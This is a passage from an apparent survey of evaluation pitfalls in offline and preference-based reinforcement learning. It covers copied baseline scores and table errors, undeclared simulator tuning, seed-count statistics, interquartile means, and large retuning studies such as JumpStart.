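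DPR may have avoided the collapse because its rewards can't be negative. The reward for a state-action pair is the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over different amounts of noise. For $D = 0.5$ this is 0.69, and for $D$ near 0 it is close to 0. An agent in Hopper therefore always gains something by staying upright. Uni-RLHF's simple model can give negative rewards, which may encourage the agent to fall. A CQL run with a constant reward of 1 would show how much of the 94.71 comes from this effect.

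Other scores changed as much between the two papers. With the transformer and crowdsourced labels, IQL scored 22.65 ± 0.80 on hopper-medium-replay in Uni-RLHF and 88.77 ± 2.25 in the re-run. TD3+BC scored 99.42 ± 0.94 on hopper-medium in Uni-RLHF and 22.35 ± 11.00 in the re-run. Differences between seeds can't explain gaps this large. If each team trained the reward model once and used it for every seed, the standard deviations would leave out the variation between reward models, which may be larger than the variation between seeds.

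One of these changes affects a conclusion of Uni-RLHF. With CQL and crowdsourced labels, its transformer averaged 55.7 on the walking robots, and its simple model averaged 50.1. If we replace the transformer's 52.97 on hopper-medium-replay with the re-run score of 1.81, its average drops to 50.0 and it no longer leads the simple model. In Pang and colleagues' own runs, the transformer is ahead again by almost five points, but mainly because of halfcheetah-medium-expert.

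### How copying spreads errors and mismatches

Some of the numbers in Uni-RLHF are in the wrong place. For IQL with the transformer and scripted labels, Uni-RLHF reports a score of 64.42 ± 21.52 on hopper-medium-replay, but in CORL this is the score of TD3+BC with the true reward. Pang and colleagues copied the number into their own table, next to a re-run that gave 52.21 ± 3.04. The error also affects the comparison of simple and transformer rewards. On the four walking datasets that Kim and colleagues used, Uni-RLHF's transformer averages 85.8 with scripted labels, but 82.7 with the re-run score for hopper-medium-replay.

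In its true-reward column for TD3+BC, Uni-RLHF lists CORL's IQL scores for all three Walker2d datasets, but the average printed below them, 76.45, matches the correct TD3+BC scores. Pang and colleagues list the correct scores, so they probably took them directly from CORL.

Differences between dataset versions are harder to notice, because every number can be correct. On the nine walking datasets, CQL's "-v2" scores are on average 13.7 points higher than those in the original D4RL table from 2020. A new method that is as good as CQL would seem to beat it by this much if its developers ran it on "-v2" and copied CQL's scores from that table. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, for example, takes its baseline scores from both versions. The Hopper score traced above doesn't have this problem, since CORL, Uni-RLHF and DPR all use "-v2".

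Papers also differ in which policy they evaluate. Some report the score at the end of training, others the best score at any point during training. Tarasov and colleagues give both:

| Algorithm, with the true reward | Final policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, hopper-medium-replay | 64.42 | 98.12 |
| CQL, hopper-medium-replay | 95.11 | 101.63 |
| Behavioural cloning, average of nine datasets | 50.40 | 70.15 |
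| CQL, average of nine datasets | 78.28 | 84.68 |

To find the best policy, researchers have to test many policies in the simulator, which is impossible if the agent must learn entirely offline. The best score also tends to come from a lucky evaluation. If a paper reported the best scores for its own method but copied final scores for the baselines, it could show a 20-point improvement even if both methods were behavioural cloning.

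Tu and colleagues report the scores of final and best policies in separate columns. Their method, DTR, combines a policy that imitates high-return trajectories with one that looks for actions of high estimated value. Its final policies average 82.88 and its best ones 85.10. In the text, they also compare DTR's best policies with an earlier method, FTB, whose score they copied. They say DTR leads by 11.0%, but the averages in their table give 9.9%.

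Papers that copy scores can also leave out how many seeds produced them. A standard deviation of 5.27 implies a standard error of 3.0 with three seeds, 2.6 with four and 2.4 with five. Pang and colleagues state that they used five seeds, but this can't be true of the columns they copied. A reader who assumes five seeds for the whole table will overestimate the precision of the copied means.

A preference method's score also depends on its labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPPO and trained it on 100 to 500 comparisons per dataset. Tu and colleagues copied six of DPPO's scores into a table where their own method had 2,000 comparisons per dataset, from different labellers. More labels might not have helped DPPO much. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with IQL, DPR averaged 76.9 with 50 comparisons and 78.8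 with 2,000. It still averaged 64.8 with only two, which also suggests that scores on these datasets depend little on the preferences. Only rerunning DPPO with more labels could show whether the same is true of it.

The same table includes a better comparison for DTR. Tu and colleagues adapted an existing method that also combines imitation with value estimates, and trained it with the same labels, number of seeds and rule for choosing the policy as DTR. It averaged 78.3, slightly above the best copied baseline and 4.6 points below DTR.

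### The case for copying

Copying scores saves a lot of computing time. According to Tu and colleagues, FTB needs 36 hours of training, compared with about 10 hours for DTR and 5 for IQL with a learned reward. If each run takes 36 hours, testing FTB on nine datasets with five seeds would take 1,620 hours on one graphics card, or more than two months. A small research group may have to choose between copying FTB's scores and leaving it out.

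Copying published scores also protects older methods from careless re-runs. The people who developed a method usually know best how to make it work, while those who re-run it have an interest in beating it. IPL, for example, scored 11 points lower on the walking robots in Gao and colleagues' re-run. TD3+BC with the transformer and crowdsourced labels had a published average of 71.8, but only 53.8 in Pang and colleagues' re-run. Relying on that re-run alone would have made the baseline much easier to beat.

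Even a good re-run can change the result of a close comparison. Pang and colleagues re-ran DTR and got an average of 81.49, close to the 82.88 that Tu and colleagues had reported. Replacing DTR's reward with the conditional version of DPR raised the average to 82.52, which is above the re-run but below DTR's published score. The re-run is the right comparison because only the reward changed, but a one-point gain is weak evidence when two runs of the same method differ by more than that.

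Finally, shared scores make papers easier to compare. If every team produced its own score for CQL, readers could not tell whether a new method beat CQL because it was better or because that team's CQL run was worse. This was one reason Tarasov and colleagues created CORL. They published the code, settings and complete training logs behind their scores so that others could use the scores without rerunning anything. Their CQL average of 78.3 on the nine walking datasets is more credible because it is close to the 77.6 in Kostrikov and colleagues' table.

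This defence works well for CORL's true-reward scores, as long as the new method uses the same dataset version and reports the scores of its final policies. It doesn't work for learned rewards, because CORL's settings were never tuned for them. A copied score for a preference method is a fair baseline only if the labels are also the same and the original team tuned the method for that kind of reward.

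Copying can also make a new method look too good. On six Adroit datasets, Uni-RLHF's scores for IQL with the simple reward average 21.1. Tu and colleagues reran this baseline and got 38.1, which reduced DTR's lead from 28 points to 11. They don't state in that table whether the scores are for final or best policies, so part of the difference may come from the choice of policy.

Researchers who can't repeat every experiment can still re-run a baseline on one or two datasets and report both the copied score and their own. The best candidates are datasets where the copied score is surprisingly low, especially if it is below that of behavioural cloning. CQL's score of 2.1 on hopper-medium-replay, where behavioural cloning scores about 30, would have been an obvious one to check first. The re-run should include a search for settings that suit a learned reward.

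## Undeclared tuning and the statistics of a few runs

To re-run a baseline fairly, researchers need to search for good settings, but it isn't obvious how to do this in offline reinforcement learning. Offline methods are supposed to learn without access to the environment, yet researchers usually choose settings by training several policies, testing them in the simulator and keeping the best. Many papers don't report how many policies were tested.

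### Tuning an offline method in the simulator

In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues object that this practice is "against the spirit and formulation of offline RL". They give the example of CQL, whose developers built it on online algorithms with settings that already suited the benchmark's environments, then chose the learning rate by running trained policies in those environments.

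In preference-based work, such tests also leak information about the hidden reward, which the method is supposed to infer from comparisons.

Choosing settings from the recorded data alone is difficult because the data contain only the outcomes of actions that were taken. Liu and colleagues trained 90 CQL policies for Atari games and estimated their values with fitted Q evaluation, a standard technique for judging a policy from recorded data. The estimates correlated poorly with the policies' true scores.

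They also prove that, in the worst case, picking the best policy from data is as hard as estimating a policy's value. If we had a reliable way to pick, we could add a first step to the task in which the agent either accepts a fixed payment and stops, or continues with the policy we want to value. If accepting the payment is the better choice, the policy is worth less than the payment. By repeating this with other payments, we could estimate the policy's value as precisely as we liked. Known limits on estimating a policy's value therefore apply to picking the best policy. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of recorded episodes needed can grow like $A^{H-1}$, which is about 275 billion for 4 actions and 20 steps.

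Real datasets may be much more favourable than the worst case. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) learned several models of the environment from the data and chose settings using the models' predictions and the uncertainty in those predictions. This worked about as well as a search with test episodes, or better. But they write that existing methods still rely on undocumented tuning in the environment.

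### Four versions of the problem

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have been solving different problems under the name "offline RL". They distinguish four versions by how much interaction with the environment each allows.

| Version | Trained offline | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One policy | No contact | No changes |
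| Selection before deployment | Several policies | A limited number of tests to pick one | No changes |
| Selection after deployment | Several policies | No contact | Switching between policies according to their results |
| Offline-to-online | One policy | Limited contact | Further training on new data |

Most papers implicitly address policy selection before deployment, but set no limit on the number of tests. Their scores are hard to compare because one team may have tested far more policies than another. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats testing and further training as competing uses of one limited budget.

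Jackson and colleagues also define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter that is fixed across all datasets. Researchers who give an algorithm different settings or ranges for each task are in effect proposing a different method each time.

Some recent papers at least declare how they tuned. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tuning on two tasks from each domain with four seeds. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) criticises tuning for each dataset as overly optimistic and uses the same settings throughout each domain. It takes IQL's $\tau$ and $\beta$ from earlier work on the same kinds of task, so its count excludes any tests used to find those values.

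### Choosing among policies with noisy tests

To measure how a method performs with a given amount of tuning, Jackson and colleagues simulate the tuning itself:

1. They draw 20 settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each.
2. They run every policy for a large number of episodes and store the returns. A policy's average return serves as its true score.
3. They draw 8 of the 20 policies at random.
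4. A bandit algorithm, which divides trials between options of unknown value, repeatedly picks one of the 8 and sees the return from a single episode. It favours policies with a high average so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
5. After each episode, they note which policy looks best and record its true score.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 500 times and average the results.

The resulting curve shows the expected score after one test episode, two episodes and so on. Papers with unlimited tuning report scores from roughly the far end of this curve, but a hospital or a robotics company may only be able to run the first few episodes.

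Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC had the top score at one or more episode counts on five datasets, and IQL did on four. On the datasets that did not involve locomotion, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat behavioural cloning. Their developers originally tested them only on simulated locomotion.

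More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On hopper-medium, some of the ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average but a higher best episode than policies that were better overall. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose one policy always scores 90, while three others score 100 in half of their episodes and 60 in the rest, for an average of 80. A policy picked at random has an expected true score of 82.5. After one test of each, an erratic policy looks best unless all three had a bad episode, which has a probability of 1/8. The expected true score is now

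$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 80 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 90 = 81.25$$

so the tests have made the choice slightly worse. Further episodes would eventually correct the mistake. Jackson and colleagues found a deeper dip when the bandit had more policies to choose from.

In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to their own method, BGP, in a maze where teleporters send a four-legged robot to a random exit. They searched over 60 settings.

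| Test episodes | 1 | 5 | 13 | 35 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate (%) | 65 | 71 | 76 | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| 95% interval | 12–88 | 30–88 | 50–88 | 62–88 | 63–88 | 67–88 |

The three best baselines that Bae and colleagues mention scored 53%, 42% and 39% after tuning for this task. They conclude that a single, arbitrarily chosen setting of BGP beats these baselines. This is true on average, but the interval after one episode reaches down to 12%, so a user with one try could do much worse than the tuned baselines. They also didn't apply the same procedure to the baselines, so it is unclear how BGP compares with them at equal budgets.

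### An earlier study of tuning budgets

The idea of reporting scores by tuning budget is several years older. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) calculated how good the best policy would be on average if researchers could test only some of their trained policies. They used published results for a Hopper task from another benchmark, NeoRL. The table gives raw returns for three of the seven algorithms. PLAS is an offline method that keeps its actions close to those in the data.

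| Policies tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 |
| PLAS | 1475 | 1833 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | – |

In the behavioural-cloning row, for example, the three policies must have scored about 1390, 1813 and 2179, which average 1794. If we test two at random, the better one scores 1813 in one of the three possible pairs and 2179 in the other two, so the better score averages 2057.

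CQL had 30 settings, PLAS 15 and behavioural cloning 3. An ordinary results table would show only the last number in each row, which puts CQL far ahead, with a lead of 325 points over PLAS. That lead falls to 96 points if 15 settings are tried for each. With up to four settings tried, behavioural cloning does best, though its lead over CQL is small.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then compared behavioural cloning, CQL and TD3+BC on simulated finance, energy management and industrial control, giving each method the same number of settings. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when they could test only a few policies. They measure their budget in policies and assume that each test reveals a policy's true quality. Jackson and colleagues count single episodes instead, which is why distractor policies show up in their results.

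### New methods from the critics

Jackson and colleagues also propose two methods. TD3-AWR combines ReBRAC with IQL's weighted imitation. Its curve was better than ReBRAC's at every point on six of the nine datasets and worse at every point on one. It was better than IQL's on seven. MoBRAC, which learns a model of the environment, beat the earlier model-based methods on most of the datasets.

They put old and new methods through the same procedure, which makes these comparisons fairer than most. But they decided to combine ReBRAC and IQL after seeing those two do best on the same nine datasets, and the tuning budget doesn't include that information. Good results on other datasets would be stronger evidence for TD3-AWR.

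One of their baselines also looks weak. They write that their implementations match earlier ones in performance, but their CQL averages 62.7 on the nine usual walking datasets, compared with 78.3 in CORL. On hopper-medium it scored 7.6, while behavioural cloning scored 55.7. They left CQL out of their unified algorithm because of its "substandard performance". This doesn't affect the comparison of TD3-AWR with ReBRAC and IQL, but their results are poor evidence about what CQL can do.

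### How much the best of several runs exceeds the average

Undeclared tuning can raise a score even if every setting is equally good. Suppose researchers run $n$ settings once each, and the scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score will on average exceed the true mean by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

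where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The integral is about 1.42 for $n = 8$ and 1.87 for $n = 20$.

Jackson and colleagues report how much their implementations varied over five training seeds, so we can convert this selection effect into normalised points.

| Algorithm and dataset | Mean ± standard deviation | Best of 8 adds | Best of 20 adds |
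|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, halfcheetah-medium | 48.5 ± 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| IQL, walker2d-medium-replay | 82.8 ± 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| IQL, hopper-medium | 64.7 ± 5.6 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| TD3+BC, hopper-medium-replay | 51.1 ± 24.0 | 34.2 | 44.8 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because scores this spread out are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. For ReBRAC on the same dataset (84.4 ± 26.8), the formula predicts a best score of 134, far above what methods achieve there.

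On hopper-medium, a team that tried 20 equally good settings of IQL and reported the best run would seem to beat a single run of the same algorithm by about ten points. Averaging each setting over four seeds would halve that gap. If both methods get the same number of tries and are equally noisy, the gap largely cancels out. If one method is noisier, it benefits more from the same number of tries.

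The remedy is to choose a setting on some seeds and report its score on new ones, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments with wrong rewards. Researchers who recommend a method need to do this because they are making a claim about what other people will get when they train it again. A company that wants only one good robot controller doesn't, since it can deploy the lucky policy itself.

Reporting the best point on a training curve has a similar effect. In their Meta-World experiments, Hejna and Sadigh reported the highest five-seed average on each curve, for both MR and IPL. With 2,000 comparisons, MR's scores had an average standard deviation of 13.1 and IPL's 4.0, so MR probably gained more from this choice.

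### What five seeds can show

On hopper-medium-replay, Hejna and Sadigh's re-run of MR scored 70.20 ± 35.0. The 35.0 is the standard deviation over five seeds, so the standard error of the average is $35.0/\sqrt{5} = 15.7$. Readers could easily misread the score as meaning that the true average lies between 35 and 105.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true average 95% of the time. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the common approximation of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, which here gives 39.5 to 100.9. With only five seeds, however, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, and such intervals would capture the true average only about 88% of the time. The correct multiplier for five normally distributed scores is 2.78, so the interval becomes

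$$70.2 \pm 2.78 \times 15.7 \approx 27 \text{ to } 114$$

The upper end is higher than any method is likely to score on this dataset, which suggests that the scores aren't normally distributed. Four runs at about 86 and one at 8 would produce this mean and standard deviation. In that case, MR would usually match Preference Transformer's 84.5 and occasionally fail completely. Checking this would require the individual scores.

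We can also estimate how many seeds a reliable comparison would need. For two methods with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, gives examples of how many seeds are needed to detect a gain when the standard deviation is five percentage points: 16 for a gain of five points, 44 for three and 99 for two. For IQL on hopper-medium, where the standard deviation was 5.6, detecting a gain of two normalised points would take about 120 seeds. In tests for *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds weren't enough to rank the methods. With ten seeds, the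 interval extended about 5% either side of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

Averages over several datasets are more precise than single scores. If the runs are independent, the standard error of MR's average over Hejna and Sadigh's eight datasets is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{8} \frac{s_m^2}{5}} \approx 2.1$$

where $s_m$ is the standard deviation on dataset $m$. The first published MR average, from eight seeds, has a standard error of about 1.8. The 16-point difference between the two is almost six times its own standard error of 2.7, so chance differences between seeds can't plausibly explain it.

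Selection can't explain much of it either. Hejna and Sadigh used the same reward-model settings on all eight datasets. Even picking the best average out of 20 equally good settings would have added only about $1.87 \times 2.1 \approx 4$ points. But MR's 4.5-point lead over Preference Transformer's published average is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

These calculations cover only the variation between seeds. The algorithms' settings add further variation, and Omi and colleagues found that their ranking depends substantially on how researchers tune them.

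### The interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues brought these problems to wide attention in online reinforcement learning. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled small groups of these runs to see how much a published result would have changed with different seeds. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs.

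The median score over the games, which is the usual summary, varied so much that it was still substantially uncertain with 50 runs. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although DER's published score was lower. A third algorithm, CURL, had seemed better than DER because its developers reported maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

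Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined published results on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were reported to beat, and concluded that many of the claimed improvements were spurious.

To get more out of a few runs, they recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the normalised scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each and scores sorted from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(MN)}$, where $MN$ is divisible by four, it is

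$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN} \sum_{i = MN/4 + 1}^{3MN/4} x_{(i)}$$

The eight scores 5, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 300 have a mean of 80.6 because of one extreme value, while their interquartile mean is 57.5. The median is also 57.5, but it depends only on the middle two scores, so in Agarwal and colleagues' tests it needed many more runs than the interquartile mean to detect the same improvement.

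The interquartile mean can hide failed runs. If MR's five runs on hopper-medium-replay were four scores of 86 and one of 8, trimming one run from each end would give a mean of 86. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would reveal the failed run.

They estimate uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. They resample $N$ runs for each task, allowing repeats, calculate the interquartile mean, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. On the Atari games, this worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment before trusting such intervals. The number needed probably depends on the summary statistic and on how many tasks it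 combines.

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two methods are equally good. If two means of 70 and 80 each have a standard error of 3, their 95% intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 and excludes zero. Researchers should therefore calculate an interval for the difference.

These recommendations have spread unevenly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends bootstrap intervals, with a correction when a study makes many comparisons. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means and bootstrap intervals alongside the usual means and standard deviations. Bae and colleagues report their tuning budget for one maze in an appendix, but their main table still gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. Such a table meets the checklist of NeurIPS,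 a leading machine-learning conference, which requires error bars or similar information and an explanation of what they represent.

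## Large studies that retune every method

Running more seeds makes a baseline's score more precise but doesn't correct bad settings. For JumpStart, Omi and colleagues tuned ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets each, training 162,864 policies in nearly a million GPU hours. Smaller studies had been retuning older methods since 2021, and several traced apparent progress to something other than the new method's main idea.

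### Retuning before JumpStart

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they had to change an online algorithm to make it work offline. They took TD3, a standard online algorithm, and added a term that makes the policy imitate the data. The new method, TD3+BC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

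Here $a$ is the recorded action, so the second term penalises the policy for departing from the data. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between the two terms the same if all rewards become ten times larger. Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha = 2.5$ on every dataset. Their only other change was to rescale the state features.

TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 on 15 walking-robot datasets. Fisher-BRC, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 974.6 but took more than three times as long to train. Fujimoto and Gu also removed the smaller changes that Fisher-BRC and CQL make to their base algorithms, such as different networks and learning rates. Both methods then did much worse on many datasets, so their scores had depended heavily on these changes. One of the changes in Fisher-BRC adds a constant bonus to every reward, which in Hopper rewards the agent for staying upright.

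Fujimoto and Gu's CQL baseline looks weak, however. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data it scored 27.1, while behavioural cloning scored 67.6. They ran the official code and note that it scores below CQL's published results. The near-tie with Fisher-BRC is therefore better evidence for TD3+BC than the 215-point lead over CQL.

An older method can also seem outdated because new papers leave it out. Tarasov and colleagues remark that recent work often omits AWAC, a method from 2020, yet in their library, CORL, it averages 62.0 over 30 datasets and IQL averages 61.9. The tie depends on three Maze2D datasets. Without them, IQL would lead by about eight points, mostly because of AntMaze, where IQL averages 57 and AWAC averages 19. On the nine walking datasets, IQL leads by only two points.

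TD3+BC became a weak baseline as other methods adopted better networks. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists design choices that several later methods had and TD3+BC lacked, including deeper networks and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. ReBRAC is TD3+BC with such features added and tuned for each dataset. In CORL, ReBRAC averages 89.7 on the walking datasets and 78.4 on AntMaze, compared with 76.5 and 19.3 for TD3+BC. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested layer normalisation on its own on two walking datasets. Adding it only to TD3+BC's value network made training faster and more stable. Part of a later method's lead over TD3+BC may therefore come from a better network.

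*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* varied 20 implementation choices. CRR, another method based on weighted imitation, originally scored a total of 525.2 on the nine walking datasets, far below IQL's 692.4. With better choices it scored 702.3. The most important changes were adding a second value network, so that CRR could use the lower of two estimates, and adding layer normalisation. Removing them from the improved version lowered the score by 20.8% and 16.5% respectively. CRR's original deficit therefore came mostly from its implementation. Its ten-point lead after tuning is weak evidence that it is better than IQL, because the study tuned CRR on the same nine datasets.

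### How much network size explains

In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) ran over 50,000 experiments to find out why offline algorithms got worse with more data. A simulated humanoid learned to stand from recordings of agents that were learning to stand, to walk or to run. It failed almost completely when trained on all three datasets combined.

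Cetin and colleagues tested several explanations, including too much caution and unreliable value estimates, and found the most support for the networks being too small. The usual networks had two layers of 256 units. The large version had five layers of 1,024 units for the policy and three of 256 for the value estimates. The table shows total scores for four simulated robots on mixed data. A score of 100 per robot would match the best recorded trajectories.

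| Algorithm | Usual networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 284.8 | 373.0 |
| AWAC | 276.4 | 355.9 |
| TD3+BC | 276.2 | 370.2 |

Larger networks added between 80 and 94 points, while the three algorithms differed by at most 17 points at either size. A team that compared its own large-network method against standard IQL could easily have credited its algorithm with gains that came from the networks.

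On D4RL, IQL with large networks scored a total of 810.7 on the nine walking datasets and 463.1 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with Diffusion-QL's published scores of 790.7 and 417.8. Network size made a large difference on AntMaze but very little on the walking datasets, so IQL's improvement on the walking datasets must have other causes. Cetin and colleagues had also tuned several settings for each dataset, trained five value networks instead of two, and reported the better result from two ways of choosing actions during testing.

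They copied Diffusion-QL's scores and didn't try the method with larger networks. Their results show that simple methods could do much better than the scores published for them, but not that diffusion policies are useless. They say they weren't trying to establish which algorithm is best.

### How JumpStart searched and scored

Omi and colleagues tuned every algorithm with the same kind of search. Half of their 114 datasets involve continuous control, mostly of simulated robots, and half come from Atari games. Four of the ten algorithms estimate values (BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC). The others are Decision Transformer, plain behavioural cloning, a filtered version that imitates only the trajectories with the highest returns, and three imitation methods that predict several actions at once (ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy). They ran only five of the ten algorithms on Atari.

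For nearly every combination of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 settings. They drew some at random and chose others with a search method that concentrates on regions where earlier settings did well. They tested each final policy in 100 episodes. The best settings were hardly more likely than the rest to lie at the edge of the search ranges, so wider ranges would probably not have helped much.

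An algorithm's score on a dataset is the average over its best 25% of settings, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the average return in the dataset is 1. Omi and colleagues combined these scores using the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 1, so a score above 1 counts the same as a score of 1. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 have shortfalls of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which gives a gap of about 0.17.

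To check this scoring, they retrained the setting at the 95th percentile for each combination with five new seeds. The overall scores were almost the same, so lucky runs don't explain the results.

For comparison, the researchers ran the official code of BCQ, CQL, Decision Transformer, IQL and ReBRAC with published settings and three seeds. They followed the developers' tuning advice where there was any, and otherwise used the settings for the most similar dataset.

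### Tuned models against published settings

On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs cover, the tuned models did much better overall. With published settings, the older method, BCQ, was ahead of IQL, but after tuning IQL was ahead on both measures. In this case, poor settings had hidden an improvement instead of creating a false one.

The original developers had chosen their settings for other datasets, and Omi and colleagues transferred those settings to new ones, so these results don't show that the developers tuned carelessly. Preference papers often transfer settings in this way, as Choi and colleagues did with IPL and DPPO.

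Full tuning roughly doubled the scores of six algorithms in a test on 25 held-out environments. Their interquartile mean was 0.47 with the default settings of d3rlpy, a widely used software library, and 0.93 after full tuning. Omi and colleagues also built new defaults by taking the best 10% of settings from other environments and using the median value of each hyperparameter. These defaults raised the mean to 0.70, achieving half the gain from full tuning without any tests in the new environment.

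### Settings, seeds and the size of the search

Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied between hyperparameter settings with how much they varied between seeds. Settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outliers. They conclude that running more seeds can't make up for a poor hyperparameter search.

The 92% figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The search tried each setting only once, so the variation between settings includes chance differences between seeds. The ranges were also wide, with learning rates generally running from 0.00001 to 0.01, and few researchers would seriously consider that whole range. Among the best 25% of settings, settings and seeds caused about equal variation. The choice of settings therefore matters most to a team that hasn't yet found good ones, as is often the case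 when someone runs another group's method on new data.

Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials. In continuous control, the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle than the scores, so a team can find a strong version of each baseline and still have too little information to rank them. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials while the best scores kept rising.

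Many groups would struggle to run even 25 trials per baseline. With five baselines and nine datasets, that means 1,125 training runs. Tu and colleagues report five hours per run for IQL with a learned reward. At that rate, the runs would take almost eight months on one graphics card.

Tuning only the settings that are usually tuned can also miss the one that matters most. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest association with the score for every algorithm. In continuous control, the strongest association was with the discount factor for BCQ, the strength of the imitation penalty for ReBRAC and the number of units per layer for Decision Transformer. The most important setting often changed between datasets.

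### Behavioural cloning as a baseline

In CORL, behavioural cloning came last of ten methods on the walking datasets, and its filtered version came second to last. In JumpStart, both ranked near the middle on continuous control. On Atari, the filtered version came first with an interquartile mean of 0.986, followed by plain cloning with 0.953 and CQL with 0.911. These three scores are too close to rank with confidence, but all are far above BCQ's 0.052.

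Omi and colleagues attribute the improvement in continuous control to tuning, but the data probably contributed too. Six of D4RL's nine usual walking datasets mix good and bad behaviour, and a method that imitates everything copies both. In CORL's results, plain cloning scores an average of 41 points below IQL on these six datasets, but only 13 points below it on the other three, which each come from a single policy. JumpStart's versions of the walking tasks all come from single policies. The Atari data for each game also come from one expert, so it is not surprising that a method built to copy an expert does well.

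Behavioural cloning still fails on some tasks after extensive tuning. In the two large AntMaze datasets it scored 0.004 and 0.007, while IQL scored about 0.3 on the "diverse" one. ACT, a more elaborate imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, scored 0.804 and 0.745 on the same datasets and had the best overall result in continuous control.

ACT ignores the reward. Its success shows that a high score on many of these datasets, including the mazes, is not evidence that a method used the reward well. A preference paper that compares its method only with other reward-based methods could miss this. Adding a well-tuned imitation method to the results table would be an easy safeguard.

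### Choosing the datasets can choose the winner

Omi and colleagues compare two rankings using Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of algorithms that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

Here are the JumpStart scores of four algorithms on two datasets:

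| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen-complete | 1.028 | 0.885 | 0.221 | 0.028 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 1.005 | 0.960 | 1.051 | 0.910 |

Four algorithms form six pairs. IQL ranks below Decision Transformer and plain behavior cloning in the kitchen but above both on HalfCheetah, so two pairs change order. The other four keep their order, so Kendall's $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

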